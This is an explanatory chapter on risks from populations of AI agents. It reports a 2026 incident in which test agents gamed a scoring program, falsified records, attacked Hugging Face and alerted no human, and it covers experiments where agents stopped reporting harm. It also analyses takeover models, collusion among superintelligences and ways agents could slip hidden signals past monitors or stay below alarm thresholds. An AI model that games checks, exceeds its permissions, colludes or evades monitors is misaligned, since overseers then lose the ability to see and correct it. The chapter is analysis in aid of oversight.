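Temporary control can still be valuable. A year of reliable oversight could allow people to discover how a system fails, use the system to develop better safeguards, and decide whether to build its successor. Partial control can also prevent many disasters, even if it can't prevent all of them. Whether temporary control leads to safety or only delays disaster depends on how quickly overseers reduce the risk from one system to the next. They would have to do this while the systems were becoming more capable, and without being able to learn from the most serious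 failure.

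## How a group of agents can behave unlike its members

Overseers may not be able to control a population of agents by checking each one as they would a single AI system. Agents that each pass their tests can still do harm together, as when 10,000 agents overload a website with their combined requests. A group can also do things that its members would not do alone.

### Why checking each member is not enough

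An agent can refuse a harmful task only if it recognises the harm, and dividing the work can hide that harm. Suppose one agent lists a company's suppliers, another drafts a notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, and a third schedules the emails. Each is an ordinary office job, but together they could be used to steal the company's payments. An agent that hands out all the work sees the whole plan and could refuse, but if agents pass work to one another, there may be no agent that sees all of it.

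Agents also take cues from each other. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled riots by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who have to join in before that person does. Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first agent acts unprompted, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the agent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still act, but nobody would follow. The two groups have almost identical members, and testing each agent alone would not reveal that their group behaviour differs, because it would find one offender in each group.

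Developers can also train agents on a shared reward, which gives each agent a reason to help the others. Zarov and colleagues did this with their Avalon-M1 teams. During training, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But the agents did not cooperate reliably. In one scenario, eight agents were trapped underwater, and two had to leave and die so that the air would last for the other six. In all 270 runs with earlier versions of the model, enough agents left in time. In 2 of the 30 runs with the final version, the crew drew lots, but most of the chosen agents deferred to the group and the group deferred to them. The air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard.

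### A decision that every member would reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can have views and aims that differ from those of its members. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three agents may install an update on a hospital's computers only if it is authorised, tested and reversible. They vote on each condition separately:

| | Authorised? | Tested? | Reversible? | Would install it alone? |
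|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the group installs the update although each of the three agents, deciding alone, would refuse it. If they voted directly on the update, they would reject it, but the group would then contradict itself by accepting all three conditions and rejecting what follows from them. A group that stays consistent must therefore sometimes act on a view that most of its members reject.

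In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it has aims, forms a picture of its surroundings, and acts on that picture to pursue those aims. A company can qualify without being conscious. Rules for combining votes, assignments and objections can be enough to make a group an agent, and AI agents can invent such rules themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI.

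OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

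The test's developers estimated that they had unintentionally made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

#### A message board and a mistaken belief

The agents could install software from a shared internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised it could also leave notes there, and asked for help. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

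Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they believed the scoring program would read the record of each agent's work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scoring program.

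One long-running agent took over the first agent's notes and became an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for claiming shared equipment, announcing plans and vetoing them.

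The group could do some things that no member could do alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scoring program. With the others' cooperation, an agent could arrange for information about the scoring to reach them after it had stopped. Such an experiment could make the agent fail its own task, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left. In another risky experiment, an agent received permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

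#### From cheating to attack

The agents sought data held by Hugging Face that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on the company's servers.

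About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were more interested in how the scoring worked. They had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and list the reasons each agent gave:

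| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

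#### Who refused, and who told a human

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, over 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

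The agents' own rules sometimes prevented harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the group for consent. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

More often, the group weakened an agent's objections. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Granovetter's model describes this kind of reasoning, in which others' participation becomes a reason to take part.

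The investigators found no agent that alerted a person. They searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

In experiments, about 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified small parts of them. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, but people rely on the same records to learn what agents have done.

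#### How people found out

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents that cannot get a file they need start leaving each other notes in the software store |
| 26 May | Agents have used the store to reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
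| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and a message board but see no need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the store. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control, and replace it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
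| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the attack ended, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

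OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Staff repaired the software flaws they found in early July, and replacing the store erased the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the earlier board, and copies of the model were exchanging messages again within a day of restarting. This suggests the copies had learned during training to look for one another, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

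Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. The copies made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and removed some confidential details, but the investigators say they marked where important information is missing.

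### Agents that refuse but stay silent

An agent can refuse to join an attack and still not tell people about it. Zarov and colleagues studied this in three staged scenarios, which they ran 30 times with each of ten versions of Avalon-M1 saved during training. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. The third recreated the July attack, with other agents pressing those being tested to join. In each scenario, the agents being tested could report the problem to a responsible person or office.

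| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting early in training | Reporting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a committee | None of 2,400 agents did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

Reporting fell and stayed low in the first and third scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, it fell to 36–38%, recovered to 68%, then dropped to 53%. The difference between the starting and final rates could be due to chance.

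The agents usually still noticed that something was wrong. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the people in charge in at least 90% of runs with every version except the last, even after they had almost entirely stopped doing it. With the last version, they considered it in 70% of runs.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents became inward-looking because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the team. They have not tested this explanation. They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline in reporting may come from this kind of training in general rather than from the shared reward. They cite earlier work in which single agents also reported less when tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting.

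Avalon-M1 is also much less capable than the leading models. It has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time. Its developers used several orders of magnitude less computing power for this kind of training than leading companies do. A stronger model, or the same one with more training, might behave differently.

The near-perfect refusal rates are therefore only modestly reassuring. In the real incident, which involved different models, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack after days of asking for help, sharing ways to cheat and tampering with records. A test that begins by asking an agent to join an attack could miss this gradual build-up.

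### One mind or many agents?

Commentators disagree about how to describe such a group. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which he says may be "better viewed as having one single mind". Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes it in more ordinary terms, as agents that divide the work, leave notes for one another and try something else when they get stuck. Understanding AI mentions the criticism that "swarm" makes a neutral technical development sound frightening or human, but defends the word because the agents were mostly clones working together.

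Much of what happened in July fits the simpler view that many similar agents were responding to the same incentives. They had the same kind of impossible task, and most ran on the same model. The agent that started the main board did not know others had begun exchanging messages elsewhere a few hours earlier, so at least two agents had the idea independently. Agents also protected their own interests. One abandoned a risky experiment because the agent might have failed its own task as a result. Many volunteers for such experiments believed they would be disqualified anyway and had little to lose.

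The group was also often disorganised. Agents overwrote each other's work and argued about it, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them, which a single mind would not need to do.

However, individual incentives do not explain all of the agents' behavior. Agents routinely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators saw no sign of agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the general work to others. One agent with a lot of time left agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to. The project also outlasted its members. Agents left notes for their successors, and after 13 July a later group found the board and adopted its system of signatures.

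These views are more compatible than they sound. A company can pursue an aim for decades even though its employees come and go and most work for a salary. For a few days, the agents came close to being a group agent by List and Pettit's standard, because they gathered information, changed their plans and kept pursuing the same aim. But nearly all the agents that joined wanted to know how the scoring worked, so the attack is not a clear example of a group with an aim that no member holds. Nobody had assigned them this aim, and they reinforced it in one another.

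#### What the answer changes

The way to stop the group depends on which explanation is best. If the agents were mainly responding to incentives, OpenAI could have prevented much of the trouble by removing the impossible tasks and explaining how the scoring worked. If it had only cut off communication, many agents would probably have kept trying to cheat on their own.

If the group had become an agent in its own right, correcting individual members' incentives might not be enough, and other agents could replace any leaders that people removed. Overseers would have to disrupt the notes, rules and communication channels that held the group together, and expect its members to try to rebuild them.

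If the tendency came from the model that most of the agents shared, every new copy would bring it back. The developer would have to retrain the model or stop using it.

The incident provides some evidence for the last explanation, since new copies resumed exchanging messages after OpenAI had erased the old ones. It provides less evidence about the importance of leaders. The investigators' AI identified 11 agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All 11 had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling the scoring program, which could also explain the fall.

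To separate these explanations better, researchers could give copies of several models the same tasks in a secure environment, vary whether the tasks are possible and whether the agents can communicate, and remove the coordinators from some groups. No one has published such an experiment on the July agents, and investigators from METR and Redwood could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

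Overseers can choose between these responses only if they know that a group exists. In June, OpenAI's staff saw the message board but did not realise how important it was. Superhuman agents would probably be better at finding communication channels that people do not recognise. Overseers might then see thousands of separate agents, each with a good record, and have no reason to examine what they were doing together.

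## Whether rival systems would keep each other in check

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, and nearly all of them were copies of one model. Superintelligences with different owners and training might have less reason to work together. Some people therefore hope that several of them would restrain one another, as rival states do, so that none could take over and people would stay in control. This would require that no system be able to defeat the others early on, and that the systems restrain each other in a way that also protects people.

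### What makes a lead decisive

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how well rivals can resist. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that a breakthrough need not bring dominance. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until 1945, and rivals can use such a delay to catch up. Rivals also have an easier task, since they only need to be able to resist the leader. But the Soviet Union caught up partly through spies in the American project. Bostrom expected an AI project to keep its secrets better, because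 its parts would not have private interests that conflict with those of the whole.

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this contest into a simple model. The leading system prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the system behind it prepares a defence as soon as it can. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready after

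takeoff time + attack time,

and the defence is ready after

lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Both systems need the same takeoff time, so it cancels out. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind has its defence ready after 25 days and survives. A rival that is four months behind is about 100 days too late. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead. In one example, the leader is probably months ahead while attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

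Takeoff time itself makes no difference in the model, but the speed of takeoff still matters through the other terms of the formula. The model treats the lag as a fixed number of days, and a leader can do more with those days when progress is faster. In the earlier example of software that improves itself, a leader four months ahead has software about 14 times as efficient as its rival's after 26 months if *r* is 1.5, but only about 1.25 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7. A 14-fold advantage would probably shorten the leader's attack time and lengthen the time its rival needs for an adequate defence.

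The model also assumes that the leader always attacks, which is doubtful. Bostrom thought that confusion and poor coordination would hold back an AI less than they do a human government. Wu replies that an AI with several goals might find better ways to achieve them than seizing the world.

### How long leads last at present

The current race between AI developers is close. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

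These figures count models rather than companies, and some new leaders replaced an older model from the same developer. Even so, the gap between companies is small. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scores 161.0. The uncertainty in each score is many times larger than the difference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind the best closed ones. How far behind depends on what researchers measure:

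| Comparison | Estimated lag | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Epoch's general index | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch's general index | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

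The Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For hacking, AISI found that the lag, which was 6 to 10 months for earlier models, had narrowed. The gap between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The four-month estimate may be too low. It corresponds to a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index, which the leading models would need nearly seven months to gain at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Technical faults at the companies that host open models may account for some of that difference.

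Today's developers are therefore weeks or months apart. If progress stayed gradual from here, several systems would probably reach superintelligence at about the same time. But the public data cover only released models, and a company may be using a much better one internally. Followers may also catch up partly by learning from the leader's products, which they could no longer do if the leader stopped selling access. If AI research accelerated sharply, a lag of a few weeks could become a large gap in capability.

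### The ten per cent argument

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives, about a tenth of the systems will be aligned and can advocate for humanity.

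If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of *N* systems is aligned is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which is 65% for ten systems and more than 99.99% for 100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that even if most systems are unaligned, people might have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

However, the number of independent systems may be small. If three companies build superintelligences, the chance that at least one is aligned is 27%, and with five companies it is 41%. Each company might run a million copies, but copies with the same weights would mostly share the same flaws, so they would add little to that chance.

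Systems from different companies would not be fully independent either. Their developers train on much of the same text, hire from the same pool of researchers and borrow one another's methods. Most of them will probably succeed or fail together at aligning their systems, depending on whether the best-known method works or has a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for the effective size of a team gives a rough estimate of how much correlation reduces the number of independent systems. If the average correlation between the systems' alignment is 0.01, 1,000 systems count as about 91 independent ones. At 0.1 they count as about ten, and at 0.5 about two.

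Two independent systems would have a 19% chance of including an aligned one, but that is not the right figure for 1,000 correlated systems. The formula describes how reliable their average is. The chance that at least one is aligned also depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 systems depend on the same method and succeed or fail together, and a 50% chance that each succeeds or fails independently. The correlation is 0.5, as before, and the results are:

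| | One system | 1,000 independent systems | 1,000 systems with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is aligned | 10% | almost 100% | 55% |
| Chance that more than half are aligned | 10% | almost 0% | 5% |

By the standard in the first row, correlation weakens the argument for many systems, but they remain better than one. The problem in the second row is more serious. If people are safe only when most of the powerful systems are aligned, a large population is worse than a single system, because when a tenth of systems are aligned on average, a large population almost never has an aligned majority.

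Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people would need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, and the argument depends on how large that mass must be. A few aligned systems might be enough to expose a plot or defend a city, but they might not be enough to protect people from a pathogen that any one of the other 900 could release. Nobody has measured the correlation, and the 10% is only an illustration.

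### Deals that leave people out

Unaligned systems could have very different goals and still prefer a deal to a fight. For example, two equally strong systems might compete for 100 units of resources, knowing that a war would destroy 20 of those units. Each can expect 40 units from fighting and 50 from splitting the resources peacefully. They could make this deal without offering people anything.

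People would have some bargaining power if they could still help or obstruct the systems. If they controlled power stations that supplied 10 of the 100 units, the systems would have a reason to offer them a share. But the systems would also have a reason to take over the power stations before negotiating.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their model that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. If the systems could make agreements that none could break, they might in effect become a singleton, and people would face a single power even though no system had defeated the rest.

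Superintelligences might make such agreements more easily than people do. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. A program that can verify how another will respond may be able to cooperate where a human negotiator would have to rely on trust. The essay presents this as a way for AI assistants to help people reach agreements, but unaligned systems could use the same method to make agreements with each other.

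It is unclear whether AI systems built on neural networks could verify one another's intentions by inspecting each other's weights, since reading billions of weights reveals little about how a network will behave. Without a way to verify intentions, the systems might have as much trouble trusting each other as people have trusting them. A superintelligence might solve that problem, but it might also learn to hide its intentions from other superintelligences.

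Bargaining could also help people if some of the systems were aligned. An aligned system could refuse any deal that did not protect people. If the other systems had to give up little to protect people, even a fairly weak aligned system might secure that protection.

### Competition and conflict

Competition could also lead the owners of AI systems to give up control voluntarily. Suppose two companies each earn 10 while their staff review important decisions. If one lets its AI decide without review, it acts faster and earns 12, while its rival earns 6. If both drop the reviews, the extra mistakes reduce earnings to 8 each. Each company earns more by dropping its reviews whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with less money and less control.

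*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists such traps among the main dangers of a world with many powers. Laws or agreements can remove the temptation if someone can enforce them. The race to become a single dominant power would create the same pressure, though the problem would end once one power had won.

Rivalry could also lead to war, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could become "civilian casualties" even if many of the superintelligences involved were aligned. A single winner exposes humanity to one large risk, whereas rivals could expose it to a smaller risk every year. If the annual chance of a war that destroys humanity is 5%, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years is about 10%, which is also the chance that a single winner is aligned in their example. If the annual chance is 1%, the chance of avoiding such a war takes about 229 years to fall to 10%. Long-lasting rivalry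 is therefore safe only if the danger of war is very small or declines over time.

### The dangers of a single power

A single dominant system would also have dangers, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have paid too little attention to them. A single power could impose its values permanently, including on people who reject them. Ambitious people would compete for control of it, and the most ruthless might win. An accident or a successful theft at the one place that held the technology could affect everybody.

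The attempt to create a single power could also start a war. A country with nuclear weapons might attack if it believed that a rival's AI project was about to dominate the world. The danger of conflict is therefore an argument against pursuing a single dominant system as well as against having many systems.

Rivals can also notice failures that an owner misses or prefers to hide. One organisation is likely to spend less on looking for flaws in its AI than its competitors, customers and critics do together. In July 2026, OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

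Hugging Face also used another developer's AI to help defend itself during the attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was GLM-5.2, an open-weight system from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A defender may therefore get useful help from an AI weaker than the attacker's. This is one case, and it does not show how much GLM-5.2 helped.

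Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics within a week. In an example of this danger, Epoch AI has since reported that its researchers used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

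Whether rival systems make the world safer depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Weaker systems can protect themselves and their owners if defence is easier, but if attack is easier, each additional owner of a powerful system is another possible source of disaster.

### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

The case for having rival systems seems strongest if only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. But under that assumption, a group of superintelligences strong enough to stop any one member could also take over together, since nobody outside the group could stop them. People would be safe only as long as enough of the systems were unwilling or unable to join forces.

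People may be unable to find or block every plan a superintelligence might devise, even with help from weaker AIs. But not every defence has to be a superintelligent agent. Power switches and mechanical locks can still work early on, and people could use narrower AI systems to search for software flaws or check designs.

Even if only a superintelligence can stop another, people would still have some influence over the balance between them, at least at first. Governments could limit how many advanced chips each developer has. Developers could use different training methods so that their systems are less likely to share flaws. They could also restrict communication between the systems, since using one AI to check another would be safer if the two had little opportunity to make a deal.

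People could also reward a system for exposing a plot. Suppose five systems consider a joint takeover that has a 60% chance of success and would give each of them 20 units of resources if it succeeded. If failure is worth nothing, joining is worth 12 units on average to each system, so a reliable promise of 15 units to the first system that reports the plot would be worth more. But the systems would have to believe that people could still keep the promise, and a system that cared about very large or distant goals might want more than people could offer. If all five systems refused the reward for the same reason, having five would provide no more protection than having one.

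Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula suggests that, before any superintelligence exists, people could make a single winner less likely by reducing the lag between developers, making attacks slower to prepare or making defences faster. Releasing a powerful model's weights reduces the lag but also gives the model to attackers, a drawback that faster defence does not have. In the Firefox case, users would be safer if they received each security fix before attackers could study it.

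## Which oversight works on a population of agents

To influence the balance among powerful AI systems, people have to know what those systems' agents are doing, which is difficult when there is so much activity to review. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to review them. Fifteen people could have kept up if 30 seconds was enough to understand each message or file.

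Agents act far more often than they send messages. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful. Together they take ten million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The table shows what it would take to review all ten million if a person spends 30 seconds on each action and works eight hours a day. The filter in the last row is a hypothetical program that flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones.

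| What people review | Actions a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10 million | about 10,400 | 10 a day |
| A random 1% | 100,000 | about 104 | 1 every ten days |
| Actions that the filter flags | about 10,000 | about 10 | 9 a day |

Reviewing every action would take more people than there are agents. The filter makes the job manageable, but reviewers would still see about 1,100 harmless actions for every harmful one and might stop paying attention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting known bad actions in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload.

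Some forms of oversight remain practical with thousands of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, describes four forms: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and checking the results. Setting limits takes about as much work for 10,000 copies as for one, and people can discuss the overall plan with the agent that hands out the work. People cannot watch every agent, and they can check only some of the results, but a random sample can still reveal common faults. If 2% of actions break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 actions will include about 20 violations, and one person can read the whole sample in roughly a day.

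*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the overseer's job at this scale as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. But harm may come from a combination of agents, none of which deserves scrutiny on its own.

### Watching the pattern

A group of agents can cause harm without any of them sending a suspicious message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol markets in which sellers adopted pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three sellers, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms could not communicate directly. Each could learn from its rivals' prices that cutting its own was unprofitable. One seller's records would probably have shown only sensible decisions. Researchers found the effect by comparing prices across markets, but only after it had happened, and these algorithms were simpler than today's agents.

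Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for such patterns while agents work. Monitoring software would map which agents exchange information and look for clusters that are becoming tightly connected. It would also look for sudden improvements in what the group can do, especially if the group is gathering computing power at the same time.

The map is only as accurate as its data. Agents can create proxies, and an owner may delete an agent and restart it under another name. Exchanges through unmonitored channels do not appear on the map. If agents learn which level of activity triggers an alarm, they can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to be secret and to change over time. People also have to understand what an alarm means. OpenAI's staff did not understand the one that led them to the agents' message board in June 2026.

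Agents could also watch each other, but this gets harder as the group grows. An agent that can observe 20 others can observe everyone else in a group of 21, but only 0.2% of the others in a group of 10,000. *Norms at a Price* (2026) predicts that rules will weaken most where agents interact heavily and few others observe them. The July attack fits this prediction, though it is only one case.

Once overseers find a harmful pattern, they may be able to change the rules that produce it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market, where agents bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. If the agents copy early bets and ignore their own information, the operator can delay publishing the totals without having to find out which agents are responsible.

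### Knowing whose agents they are

Overseers usually need to know which agents produced a pattern, and who owns those agents, before they can act on it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every instance its own lasting identity, because overseers cannot tell thousands of copies apart if a record names only the model. Tomašev and colleagues would also link each identity to a verified legal owner, including the identities of agents that other agents create.

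Unless agents are linked to their owners, one owner can pose as many independent users. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 agents per person. If a seller owns all 50 agents that recommend it, their recommendations are worthless, but a reputation system can discount them only if it can trace the agents to their owner.

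The technical standards for such identities already exist, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. A company can register its own agents, but nobody can make a person register an agent that runs on a home computer. Cancelling an identity is also difficult when nobody tracks who relies on it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this is inconvenient for agents that work for months.

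Even perfect identification may not show who caused a particular harm. The record may be incomplete, or too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Better records and tools can help with both problems. But sometimes many reasonable actions combine to cause the harm, and no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*. When it happens, responsibility can be traced only to the whole set of agents.

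### Limits on messages, numbers and lifetimes

An owner who cannot follow everything the agents do can restrict how they work together.

#### Messages

Restricting communication can prevent agents from spreading harmful instructions or coordinating in secret. The owner can allow messages only through monitored channels and replace free text with forms. An agent that handles insurance claims might pass on only a claim number, a date and an amount. Forms are easier to check and also reduce misunderstandings, which caused about a third of the failures in one study that Reid and colleagues cite.

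However, agents may be able to communicate through anything that one can change and another can read. OpenAI's agents used a software store. Even a form leaves room for secret signals, since an agent that can choose the last two digits of an amount can send any of 100 signals. Software that rewords messages before delivery blocks many hidden signals in text, but not all. If developers reward agents for messages that the monitor rates as harmless, they may teach the agents to hide their intentions better, so Reid and colleagues advise keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

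Limits on messages also reduce what a team can achieve, because its members benefit from sharing discoveries. These limits work best for routine tasks in which the owner knows in advance what the agents need to tell each other.

#### Numbers and resources

A cap on the number of agents, their computing power or their spending is easy to understand, and the computing provider can enforce it without reading their messages. It can prevent agents from overloading a service or creating copies without limit.

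Capping the number of agents slows a group less than proportionally. With Ord's range for the parallelisability exponent, cutting a group from 10,000 agents to 1,000 makes it only 3.2 to 5 times slower. Stronger models can also make up for the agents that the cap removes. A cap on each account achieves little if the same owner can open 100 accounts, so it depends on reliably identifying owners.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents need outside limits when they share a resource. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language models managed shared fisheries and pastures. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have preserved it. The researchers did not test superhuman agents, which might understand the problem better but would not necessarily care about it.

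#### Lifetimes

An owner can also make agents stop automatically after a fixed time. This limits how long a forgotten agent can keep working and how much one agent can learn about the systems around it. The timer has to be outside the agent's control.

A population of agents can keep growing even if each agent has a time limit. If every agent runs for six hours and starts two successors before it stops, one agent becomes 4,096 after three days. Owners can prevent this by making successors inherit the original deadline or by also capping the number of agents. They also have to delete or check what agents leave behind, since the July agents left notes that let later ones continue their work. Deleting everything would be safer, but a long project would then have to start again whenever its agents expired.

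### Stopping everything an agent has started

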